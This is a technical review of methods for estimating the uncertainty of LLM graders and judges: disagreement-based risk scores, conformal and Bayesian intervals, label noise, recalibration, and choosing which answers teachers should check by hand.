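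Here $q_i$ is the panel's underlying preference on item $i$, $a_j$ is how strongly judge $j$ responds to it, and $b_j$ is the judge's general leaning. The term $\delta_c$ is the effect of condition $c$ on all judges, and $\kappa_{jc}$ is its extra effect on judge $j$.

The fitted model provides three warning signs. The predicted preference may be close to even. A judge's probability may be uncertain or conflict with the prediction from the other judges. Or the effects of the changed conditions may be large enough to move the item's probabilities a long way. The method converts each sign to a percentile among unlabelled items, $z_U$, $z_C$ and $z_S$, and combines them into a risk score:

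$$1-\big[(1-z_U)(1-z_C)(1-z_S)\big]^{1/3}.$$

A single very high percentile is enough to produce a high risk score. In one example, every judge preferred response A, but the human preferred B. The item's risk score was 0.967 despite the judges' agreement, because its sensitivity to the changed conditions was in the top fraction of a percent.

The risk score had an average AUROC of 0.70 across the five benchmarks, compared with 0.63 for vote entropy. The majority vote was wrong on 27% of all items, 15% of the half with the lowest risk scores, and 20% of the half with the lowest vote entropy. A stricter test compared only items on which the same judges had voted the same way. Vote entropy is identical for these items, so its AUROC is 0.5, while the risk score reached 0.69.

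The results suggest that a single grader's runs might be more useful if some of them used a different order or a reworded rubric, although Ba and colleagues didn't test repeated runs of one grader. Their risk score only ranks items, so a score of 0.967 doesn't mean a 96.7% chance of error. On the two smallest benchmarks, the results were too variable to show a clear advantage.

### Intervals compared with human ratings

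No published study appears to have checked credible intervals from repeated scores of individual answers against human grades for those answers. Arawjo instead tested Bayesian intervals for the average score over a set of test items. With pass or fail scores, nominal 95% intervals based on a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior contained the true average 95.6% of the time, compared with 82.5% for bootstrap intervals. Hariri and colleagues tested the coverage of Bayesian intervals on simulated data and mathematics benchmarks. Other studies tested coverage of a judge's own pass rates or of its error rates over a whole set of answers.

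The closest test, *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used conformal prediction rather than Bayesian intervals. Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from past errors. In its simplest form, it measures how far predicted ratings were from human ratings on a set of answers, then finds the distance that covers slightly more than 90% of these errors. The interval for each new prediction extends that distance above and below it. These intervals contain at least 90% of human ratings on average, as long as the new answers resemble the old ones.

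Sheng and colleagues compared nine versions of the method on 1,600 machine-written summaries, each with an average of three people's ratings from 1 to 5. They used half of the summaries for calibration. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini with the version they judged to best balance width and coverage. The "average score" weights each rating by the probability the model gave it, so the mean of many final scores sampled after the same written reasoning would approach it.

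| Quality rated | Typical distance of the average score from the human rating | Width of the 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1.04 | 2.62 | 89.6% |
| Consistency | 1.07 | 0.69 | 90.9% |
| Fluency | 1.73 | 0.92 | 89.4% |
| Relevance | 0.74 | 1.97 | 89.7% |

For fluency, the model's average score was 1.73 points from the human rating on a scale four points wide. Together with the mean squared error of 3.41, this implies that a credible interval of plus or minus half a point around the model's average would miss at least about four-fifths of the human ratings, no matter how many scores were drawn.

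The conformal interval for fluency was less than a point wide and still contained 89% of the human ratings, because the calibration data had corrected the bias. Sheng and colleagues note that the model's average often fell outside the interval. For coherence, the interval had to cover about two-thirds of the scale, so a lot of uncertainty about each summary remained after the bias was corrected.

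The calibration set also needs to be large enough. On four reasoning datasets with about 200 items each, coverage with the same judge and method fell to 84–86%. Rounding the interval endpoints to ratings that people could give raised coverage to 87–90%.

### When the reference grades are wrong

Every calibration or discrimination figure depends on labels marking which outputs are correct. In research on uncertainty, these labels often come from another automated system. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used an automated judge, of which only 14 had checked the judge against human judgments.

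They then measured the effect on question answering. Four LLMs answered factual questions, people labelled the answers as right or wrong, and seven uncertainty measures ranked the answers. Replacing the human labels with automated ones changed which measures scored well. For Qwen 7B on one set of trivia questions, the best measure had an AUROC of 0.82 with human labels, but with labels from poor automated judges it ranked sixth out of seven on average, and the worst measure usually ranked first. Better judges caused less distortion, though they still lowered the best measure's AUROC for Llama 8B from 0.92 to 0.81.

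Random labelling errors explain part of this. Let $p$ be the share of outputs labelled right that really are right, and $q$ the share of those labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty, then

$$\text{measured AUROC} - \tfrac12 = (p+q-1)\left(\text{true AUROC} - \tfrac12\right).$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.8$, a true AUROC of 0.92 becomes 0.79, while one of 0.60 becomes 0.57. The most informative measure's AUROC falls the most, as Ilia and Aziz observed. But random errors alone can't make a worse measure score higher than a better one. That can happen only if labelling errors depend on the uncertainty, for example when a judge tends to mislabel the answers in which the model was most confident.

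When a second LLM supplies the reference grades for testing an LLM grader, it may repeat the grader's mistakes and hide them from the test. Suppose the grader gets 70 of 100 grades right, all with unanimous draws, and 30 wrong, of which 20 are unanimous and 10 split. With correct labels, agreement among the draws has an AUROC of 0.67 for separating right grades from wrong ones. If the reference LLM makes the same 20 unanimous mistakes, it labels those grades as right, even though they are the errors that the uncertainty failed to detect. The grader then appears to be 90% accurate, and the AUROC rises to 1 because the only grades labeled wrong are the 10 with split draws.

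Human labels avoid most of this problem, but they can also be wrong. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on only 5 of 31 criteria for economics answers and 32 of 72 for medicine. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) found that students' expected scores on computer-science exams depended on which two people graded them, so the LLM's measured error includes some of the differences between human graders.

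Noisy labels make a well-calibrated grader look overconfident. Suppose a grader reports 95% confidence in each pass or fail verdict and is right 95% of the time. If the human labels are wrong at random 10% of the time, the verdicts will match the labels only 86% of the time. The grader's measured ECE will be 0.09, although its true ECE is 0.

Averaging human grades doesn't always help. For one of the contested Thai bar answers, Akarajaradwong and colleagues report marks of 5.5, 6 and 5.5 from three LLM judges. These marks are close to the three examiners' average of 5.3, but at least a mark below their median of 7.

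Label noise does not explain every poor result, however. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, all the text-writing LLM judges had nearly the same rank correlation with human ratings of helpfulness, 0.43 to 0.44, which suggested that noise in the ratings prevented higher correlations. But several decision models scored higher, up to 0.50. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but some of the remaining error probably came from the judges.

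### When scattered scores signal an error

Disagreement between runs is a good warning of error when a grader's mistakes are mostly close calls, where it could easily have given another grade. Suppose a grader is wrong on 10% of answers, and its runs disagree on 40% of the wrong grades and 5% of the right ones. Disagreement then raises the probability of an error from 10% to 47%, and unanimity lowers it to 7%. If most errors are instead confident mistakes that recur on every run, the runs might disagree on only 8% of the wrong grades. The probability of an error would then be 15% after disagreement and just under 10% after unanimity.

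More draws help reveal close calls. An answer with a pass rate of 0.8 gets five matching verdicts 33% of the time, ten matching verdicts 11% of the time and twenty only 1% of the time. Someone who uses five draws will miss many doubtful answers that twenty would reveal. Extra draws help much less with mistakes the grader repeats. Radharapu and colleagues tried between 5 and 30 draws per comparison and got their best calibration with 10.

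A grader that almost never varies puts a low ceiling on what any number of runs can achieve. Let $s$ be the share of answers with a split vote and $e$ the share of wrong grades. If $s$ is smaller than $e$, and every single split falls on a wrong grade, the AUROC of agreement is

$$\frac12 + \frac{s}{2e}.$$

In the *SWE Atlas* check, Claude Opus 4.5 judged each rubric criterion five times, and its verdicts disagreed on 0.8% of the criteria. If it were wrong on 5% of the criteria, the AUROC for predicting its errors from disagreement could not exceed 0.58, even if every disagreement fell on an error. The graders in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* disagreed on 10.5% of answers and were wrong on 26%, which limited the AUROC to 0.70. They reached 0.56.

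A higher temperature would produce more splits and raise this ceiling, but it would also scatter the scores of correctly graded answers. The ranking improves only if splits increase more among misgraded answers than among correctly graded ones. Radharapu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1.5 and found that 0.7 gave the best calibration for their judges. That setting may not suit another grader, or even the same grader on another exam. Li and colleagues found that the best measure varied more with the question than with the model or prompt, so a measure that identifies errors on one question may not do so on another.

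## Using human grades to recalibrate and to choose what to check

Disagreement among repeated scores is a stronger sign of error for some LLM graders and questions than for others. A teacher can measure how strong it is by grading a random sample of the answers and comparing those grades with the LLM's scores. The comparison shows how the score distribution relates to the correct grade, which helps the teacher decide which of the remaining answers to check.

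### From draws to the probability of an error

Suppose a teacher grades 200 randomly chosen answers that an LLM has scored five times each. On 160 of them the five scores match, and that score is wrong on 16. On the other 40 the scores differ, and the most common score is also wrong on 16. With a flat prior, the probability of an error on an answer the teacher hasn't graded is 17/162, or 10%, if its scores match and 17/42, or 40%, if they differ. The 95% credible intervals are roughly 6% to 16% and 26% to 55%.

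A logistic regression does the same with several summaries of the draws at once. If $p$ is the probability that the grade is wrong, $d$ the share of draws that differ from the most common score, and $w$ their average distance from it in marks, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d + \beta_2 w.$$

The human-graded sample determines the coefficients. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* fitted regressions of this kind to programming answers, with three predictors: the share of the most common score, an index of how concentrated the scores were, and the average distance from the most common score. All three predicted whether the grade was correct, but the last two added too little to justify a more complicated model. The measures were closely correlated because answers could get only five scores, so distance might matter more on a scale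 with more possible scores.

The sample of answers a teacher grades has to be random. A teacher who grades only the answers whose repeated scores disagree learns nothing about how often matching scores are wrong, and most of the errors may be in answers with matching scores.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts all of a grader's probabilities with a single number, $T$. It raises each grade's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, as sampling temperature does, but after the grading instead of during it. The best $T$ is the one that makes confidence match accuracy most closely on the human-graded sample. A value above 1 lowers the grader's confidence, and a value below 1 raises it. With repeated pass or fail verdicts, the posterior mean can serve as the starting probability. For example, ten passes in ten runs give a posterior mean of 0.917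 under a flat prior, or odds of 11 to 1. Setting $T = 2$ reduces the odds to 3.3 to 1, or a probability of 0.77.

Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model they had trained further on graded answers. The model outputs only a grade, so they could calculate the probability of every permitted grade without repeated draws. They searched for the temperature that gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE).

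| Answers | ECE before | ECE after | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| University data mining | 0.270 | 0.094 | 0.34 |
| School science | 0.089 | 0.084 | 1.17 |
| Engineering | 0.097 | 0.046 | 1.82 |

Raikote and colleagues describe such models as heavily overconfident. On the data-mining exam, however, the best temperature was well below 1, so the model had been underconfident. Using the engineering temperature there would have made its calibration worse.

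Temperature scaling never changes which grade is most probable. If an LLM grader gives a 2 wherever teachers give a 3, it will still give a 2 after scaling, but with different confidence. Correcting that severity requires a model that predicts the human grade.

### An interval for the human grade

Suppose a teacher has graded $m$ random answers, each of which also has $n$ draws. For each one, subtract the LLM's average score from the teacher's mark. Let $\bar d$ be the mean of these differences and $s_d$ their standard deviation. If the differences are roughly normal, and the priors are flat, the teacher's mark for a new answer with average score $\bar y$ has a posterior predictive distribution that is a Student's t with $m-1$ degrees of freedom and

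$$\text{centre} = \bar y + \bar d, \qquad \text{scale} = s_d\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{m}}.$$

The centre corrects for average severity. The scale covers all other differences between the two marks, including those caused by the grader's misjudgement of particular answers, the randomness of the draws and the teacher's own inconsistency.

Suppose an LLM scores the same answer ten times, each time out of 20. The scores have an average of 13.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, so the 95% credible interval for the LLM's long-run average is 12.3 to 13.7. The teacher then grades 25 other answers and gives 1.2 marks more than the LLM on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in the differences. The 95% interval for the teacher's mark on the original answer is 11.0 to 17.4, which is centred 1.2 marks higher than the LLM's interval and is more than four times as wide.

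| What the interval describes | Draws per answer | Human-graded answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's long-run average | 10 | 0 | 12.3 to 13.7 |
| Teacher's mark | 10 | 25 | 11.0 to 17.4 |
| Teacher's mark | 100 | 25 | 11.1 to 17.3 |
| Teacher's mark | 10 | 100 | 11.2 to 17.2 |

The last two rows assume that the average difference stays the same. Neither more draws nor more human grades narrow the interval much, because nearly all its width comes from how unpredictably the LLM and the teacher differ from one answer to the next.

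A constant correction won't fix a grader that scores weak essays too high and strong ones too low, as some did in the severity audit. Regressing the teacher's mark on $\bar y$ lets the correction vary with the score. For rubric levels, a table of counts is enough. For example, if the LLM's most common score was 2 on 40 graded answers, and the teacher gave two of them a 1, twenty-four a 2 and fourteen a 3, then with a uniform prior over levels 0 to 3, there is a 57% chance that the teacher would give the next such answer a 2 and a 34% chance of a 3.

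### Expert disagreement and the judge's ignorance

If qualified people would disagree about an answer, asking one of them adds another opinion but doesn't settle the grade. Lail therefore tries to estimate where an LLM judge is ignorant, rather than where experts disagree. The judge predicts what share of experts would choose each label. Lail's model treats that prediction as equivalent to a certain number of expert labels, and this number is called the trust. Suppose the trust is five and the judge predicts that 80% of experts would pass an answer. The model then starts with four passes and one fail, and two real passes from experts bring the count to six passes and one fail.

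A regression on the expert labels already collected sets the trust for each item. Its inputs are how much the prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, the judge's stated confidence, the number of expert labels on the item, and how similar the item is to labelled ones. The result is a Dirichlet distribution for the experts' label shares $p$, with mean $m$. The uncertainty about one more expert label $y$ then splits exactly in two:

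$$H(m) = \mathrm{E}[H(p)] + I(y;p).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $\mathrm{E}[H(p)]$ is the expected disagreement among experts, and $I(y;p)$ measures ignorance as the amount one more label should reveal about $p$. With a belief of one pass and one fail, total entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.28 is ignorance. With fifty of each, the total is the same, but only 0.007 is ignorance. Ranking by total entropy would give both items the same priority for expert review, although another label would reveal almost nothing about the second.

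Lail tested the split on 500 three-sided dice with known biases, where a roll stood in for an expert's label. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die, ranging from uninformative to nearly complete, and predicted the results of 100 rolls. The estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the die's true randomness. The estimate of disagreement had a correlation of 0.45 with the randomness and −0.12 with the error. The judge's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when it had no information, but only 15 for the most informative descriptions, where its predictions were almost exact. However, the regression used a measure of how informative each description was, which is a cleaner signal than a real grading task would provide.

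The test on human data used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair started with 0 to 10 of these judgments, and each rule chose 10% of the pairs to receive more.

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Most ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
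| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |

Choosing by ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by entropy, which was no better than chance. But choosing by label count did about as well as choosing by ignorance, with a difference of 0.7 and a 95% interval from −6.3 to 7.1. The comparison with entropy was exploratory, and the planned comparison, with a related score, was inconclusive. The fitted trust was nearly the same for every item, at about five labels, so the ranking mostly followed the label counts. A class with no human grades yet would have no counts to follow, so the method would need some feature that shows when the grader is unreliable.

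*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) models human and LLM judgments together, where each judgment picks the better of two responses or calls a tie. Each person has an error matrix, as in the Dawid-Skene model. Each LLM judge has a position-bias term, which the model can separate from real preference because the judge evaluates every pair in both orders. If the log-odds for response A are 2.0 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average of 1.2 reflects preference, and position bias adds 0.8 when A is first and subtracts 0.8 when it is second.

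On machine-written summaries, the entropy of the BayesJudge posterior had a rank correlation of 0.40 with disagreement among eight human raters. The posterior uses human labels, which may account for some of that correlation. When Zhang and colleagues left out one rater at a time and predicted that person's choices, the model was right 65% of the time for experts, compared with 45% for a majority vote. For crowdworkers, the model was right 42% of the time and the majority vote 65%. Recalibration therefore needs grades from the people whose standard the LLM is supposed to match. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested whether the posterior helps decide what a person should review.

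### What conformal prediction guarantees

The interval for the teacher's mark depends on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed. Conformal prediction, which Sheng and colleagues used for machine-written summaries, avoids that assumption. Suppose 99 essays have human scores, and we measure the grader's error on each. If a new essay comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. So it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 known errors, whatever the distribution of errors.

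In *Beyond the Score*, Karim, Wang and Yuan (2025) used this to produce sets of possible essay scores. They trained two small open models to score essays and defined the error as 1 minus the probability the model gave the human score. If the cut-off from the calibration essays is 0.85, the set for a new essay contains every score with a probability of at least 0.15. The results below are for Llama-3 8B with a target of 90%.

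| Essays | Possible scores | Average number in the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP, first prompt | 11 | 2.8 | 91% |
| TOEFL11 | 3 | 1.3 | 89% |
| Cambridge First Certificate | 3 | 1.7 | 88% |

The most probable score on the ASAP essays was right only 54% of the time, so reporting a set of about three scores reflects the uncertainty better. When the set contains only one score, the grade might not need review.

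The 90% is an average over essays. If one essay in nine is unusual, sets that contain the human score for 95% of ordinary essays and 50% of unusual ones still meet the target. A teacher looking at an unusual essay can't use the guarantee to find out that its set has only a 50% chance of containing the human score. A Bayesian predictive distribution gives a probability for the individual essay, but that probability is only as reliable as the model used to compute it.

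Karim and colleagues warn that changes in the topic, the candidates or their language could also weaken the guarantee. Suppose the differences between the corrected scores and the teacher's marks have a standard deviation of 1.5 marks, so an interval of plus or minus 2.5 marks around the corrected score covers 90% of the teacher's marks. If the provider's update makes the model 2 marks harsher, coverage drops to 62%. The Bayesian interval would fail in the same way. Fresh human grades would reveal the problem quickly, because 9 or 10 marks in a sample of 25 would fall outside their intervals instead of the expected 2 or 3.

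### When a check is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the calibrated probability that a grade is wrong, $L$ the loss if a wrong grade goes out, and $c$ the cost of having a person check it. If the person always gets it right, a check costs $c$ and leaving the grade alone costs $pL$ on average. Checking is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If one wrong grade is as bad as having to do ten checks, every grade with more than a 10% chance of being wrong is worth checking.

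People also make mistakes. Let $r$ be the probability that the checker corrects a wrong grade and $h$ the probability that the checker spoils a right one. The expected cost of checking is then $c + p(1-r)L + (1-p)hL$, and setting it below $pL$ gives

$$p > \frac{c/L + h}{r + h}.$$

With $c/L = 0.10$, $r = 0.90$ and $h = 0.05$, the threshold rises from 10% to 16%. In the sample of 200 answers, the teacher would then check those with differing scores (40% chance of error) and leave those with matching scores (10%).

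When errors differ in size or consequence, the expected loss replaces $pL$. Suppose the pass mark for the answer in the worked example is 12 out of 20. The draws give only a 0.6% probability that the grader's long-run average is below 12, but the recalibrated distribution gives an 8% probability that the teacher would fail the answer. If a wrong pass is more than about twelve times as bad as the effort of one check, the answer is worth checking, which the raw credible interval would not have shown.

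Studies of LLM grading often choose the threshold that maximises the F1 score instead. If a rule flags $TP$ wrong grades and $FP$ correct ones, and misses $FN$ wrong ones, then $F_1 = 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$. Flagging one more grade with error probability $p$ adds $2p$ to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score only if $p$ is greater than $F_1/2$. If the best F1 is 0.5, the rule therefore flags grades with more than a 25% chance of error. This treats missing a wrong grade as four times as bad as having to check a grade, and a school might well consider it worse than that.

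### SURE: twenty draws and four human graders

*Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* tested a procedure called SURE (Selective Uncertainty-based Re-Evaluation) on 46 graduate students' answers to 130 programming exercises and open questions. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-20b each scored every answer 20 times, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. SURE keeps the most common score if its share of the 20 scores meets a threshold. Otherwise, a person regrades the answer. The study simulated regrading by using an existing score from one of four human graders, picked at random for each flagged answer.

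The study used the first of its five assignments for tuning. The thresholds that gave the best F1 varied between models and prompts, and the study used their median, 0.7, for the other four assignments. It also pooled the three models by drawing sets of 20 from their 60 scores. The table shows the results after regrading on those four assignments.

| Grader | Probability of a correct score | Average error per question |
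|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78% | −0.045 |
| GPT-5 nano | 87% | −0.037 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89% | −0.027 |
| Three models pooled | 93% | −0.007 |
| Individual human graders | 91–95% | −0.039 to +0.016 |

All three single models still scored students too low after regrading, because many of their wrong scores had high agreement and so weren't flagged by the threshold. The pooled models did as well as a typical human grader. This comparison somewhat favours the human graders, since their scores determined which scores counted as correct, but SURE also benefits from this whenever it substitutes one of their scores.

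Small errors add up over an assignment. With the pooled models and no regrading, one student's grade was 3.2 points too low on the Dutch ten-point scale. With regrading, 84–91% of assignment grades were within the range of the human graders' grades, and none was more than 0.4 points outside it.

The study's summary reports a 40–90% saving in manual grading time. The pooled models, which were the accurate option, typically saved only 26–58% on the four test assignments. Single models often saved more because they missed more errors. These figures exclude the work of setting up and running the graders.

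On the first assignment, the study also tried to make the draws more varied. Shuffling the rubric and asking the model to act as a strict, lenient, meticulous or sloppy grader had no clear benefit. Dividing the runs between English and five other languages reduced accuracy, especially for GPT-4.1 nano. Making the sampling more random helped that model when the study used its majority score. Pooling worked best for flagging, because it more cleanly separated high-agreement answers, which were mostly right, from low-agreement answers, which were often wrong.

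The paper, posted in February 2026, includes a later reanalysis in which GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and the coding model Codestral 25.01 each scored the test answers seven times. The threshold was still 0.7, which now flagged an answer when at least three of a model's seven scores differed from its most common score.

| Method | Course grades within the human range | Largest deviation | Manual time saved |
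|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one run | 74% | 0.5 | 100% |
| GPT-5, most common of seven | 78% | 0.6 | 100% |
| GPT-5 with regrading | 87% | 0.5 | 93% |
| Pooled models, most common score | 24% | 0.9 | 100% |
| Pooled models with regrading | 96% | 0.3 | about 40% |

GPT-5's repeated scores rarely differed, so SURE flagged few of its errors. The weaker models in the pool exposed more of them, but their scores also differed from GPT-5's when GPT-5 was right, which took the human graders a lot of time. The paper suggests that large reasoning models might make human oversight unnecessary. Without oversight, GPT-5 put about a quarter of course grades outside the range of the human graders, though by at most 0.6 points. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much half a grade point matters to a student.

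### Five runs on physics answers

Chen and Wan graded each physics explanation five times with GPT-4o and flagged an answer when the normalised entropy of its five results was above 0.4, which happens when fewer than four runs agree. A four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.31, and a three-to-two split has 0.42. They report that a teacher using this rule would review 10–15% of answers and find about 40% of the likely errors, meaning grades that differ from those of both human graders.

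Their percentages for the three questions, with the final version of each prompt, work out to the following counts.

| Agreement among five runs | Answers | Likely errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 188 | 11 | 6% |
| Four agree | 29 | 8 | 28% |
| Three or fewer agree | 39 | 14 | 36% |

An answer with one dissenting run was almost as likely to be wrong as one with a wider split, although the numbers are small. Leaving the 29 answers unchecked makes sense only if missing a likely error is less than about 3.6 times as bad as doing one check. If it is ten times as bad, a teacher should review every split. This would mean checking 27% of the answers and would find 67% of the likely errors, leaving about 4% of all answers with an undetected likely error.

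Curtis reports in *Artificial Intelligence Makes the Grade* that a person takes two or three hours to grade 100 such answers, but only 15 to 20 minutes to review the flagged ones. Those 15 to 20 minutes don't include improving the prompt, which made a larger difference. On a question about a ball and a spring, GPT-4o marked students down for omitting an energy term that was zero. After Chen and Wan added explanations of this and one other problem to the rubric, likely errors fell from 16 of 83 answers to 7. Reviewing the flagged answers under the old rubric would have found only 5 of the 16. The improvement may be somewhat smaller on new answers, because Chen and Wan tested the revised rubric on the answers that had revealed the problems.

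### Using the student's other answers

Kortemeyer and Nöhl used a different signal to flag grades from a thermodynamics exam taken by 252 students who agreed to participate. GPT-4o transcribed the handwriting, and GPT-4 Turbo graded each part ten times. They then applied item response theory, which estimates an ability $\theta_j$ for each student and a difficulty $b_i$ and steepness $a_i$ for each rubric item. The probability that the student earns the credit is

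$$p_i(\theta_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)}}.$$

The uncertainty of a grade is the gap between this expected credit and the average credit from the ten runs. For a student with an ability of 1 and an item with a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1.5, the expected credit is 0.82. If the LLM gives an average of 0.1, the gap is 0.72 and a person checks the answer. Optionally, a person also checks every answer the LLM marks wrong, so that only people can deny credit.

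The LLM's grades had an $R^2$ of about 0.91 with those of the teaching assistants when it handled half the grading load, and 0.96 when it handled a fifth, where 1 is a perfect fit. Unlike agreement among runs, this method can flag a mistake that the LLM repeats ten times, as long as the grade is surprising for that student. It misses mistakes that fit expectations, such as wrongly denying credit to a weak student. If the LLM is too harsh on one item for everybody, the method will treat that item as difficult. It may also be unfair, because a human may check an answer from one student but not the same answer from another.

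### Learning from the corrections

CHiL(L)Grader accepts a grade if its confidence after temperature scaling is above a threshold, and sends the rest to a teacher. It then trains the model further on the teacher's corrections and repeats the process on the next batch. On the data-mining exam, it accepted 46 of 131 answers after one round. Raikote and colleagues measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large differences most. Kappa was 0.88 for the accepted answers and 0.54 for the others.

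Raikote and colleagues claim in their abstract that agreement was expert-level, defined as at least 0.80, on 35–65% of answers across three datasets. In the detailed results, agreement reaches that level on two of the datasets, with 35% of answers accepted in data mining and 45% in engineering. On school science questions absent from the model's training data, agreement on accepted answers was 0.76 in one batch and 0.41 in the next. They also chose the threshold partly to keep the accepted share between 35% and 65%, so that range is not itself a finding.

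After each round, the system refits the temperature using the accepted answers. The experiment had reference grades for all of these answers, but in a real course nobody would have graded them, so a teacher would need to mark a random sample of them to keep the confidences calibrated.

### How many draws to buy and when to stop

A draw is worth taking if it might change a decision, but under a fixed rule some draws can't. With 20 planned draws and a threshold of 0.7, 14 matching scores are enough to keep a grade, so the last six draws are unnecessary whenever the first 14 agree. Under a rule that sends every split to a teacher, the grader can stop at the first disagreement.

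How long to keep drawing scores while they still agree depends on the costs of a draw, a human check and a wrong grade. The earlier grader has a false acceptance rate of 15%, a false rejection rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.8 between draws. Suppose that half the answers are right, a human check costs 75 cents and a wrong grade costs as much as five checks. Chen and Wan paid $0.70 to $1.00 to grade a class's answers to one question once with GPT-4o, or about 1 cent per draw. Another draw helps only if it is a rejection that leads to a check. Its value is the probability of such a rejection times the net saving from the check, which is the expected loss avoided minus the cost of the check.

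| Acceptances so far | Chance that the next draw is a rejection | Chance that the answer is then wrong | Value of the next draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 59% | 6.0 cents |
| 2 | 2.1% | 55% | 2.8 cents |
| 4 | 1.1% | 51% | 1.2 cents |
| 5 | 0.8% | 50% | 0.9 cents |
| 9 | 0.5% | 47% | 0.5 cents |

If each draw costs 1 cent, the teacher should stop after five draws. At half a cent, the teacher should stop after nine. The numbers will differ for other graders, but when the correlation is high, the value of another matching draw always falls quickly because the effective number of draws has a ceiling. Once that value has fallen, running a different model is likely to provide more information than running the same one again.

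For the same money, human grades often reduce error more than extra LLM draws do. In the worked example, 25 human grades at 75 cents each cost about $19. The LLM's average score initially has an expected squared error of 3.69, of which 1.44 comes from being 1.2 marks too low. Using the human grades to correct the scores reduces the expected squared error to 2.34. For a class of 100, the same money would buy about 19 more draws per answer, which would reduce it only to 3.62. The teacher can also use the human-graded answers to find faults in the rubric, as Chen and Wan did.

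The number of human grades needed depends on what they are for. Twenty-five are enough to estimate the average shift between human and LLM grades to within about 0.6 marks, if the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. Checking unanimous LLM grades takes more. With a flat prior, a teacher who wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of unanimous grades are wrong has to check 58 of them and find no errors. A new model version or a reworded rubric can change both the shift and the error rate, so the teacher should save some of the human grading for after such a change.
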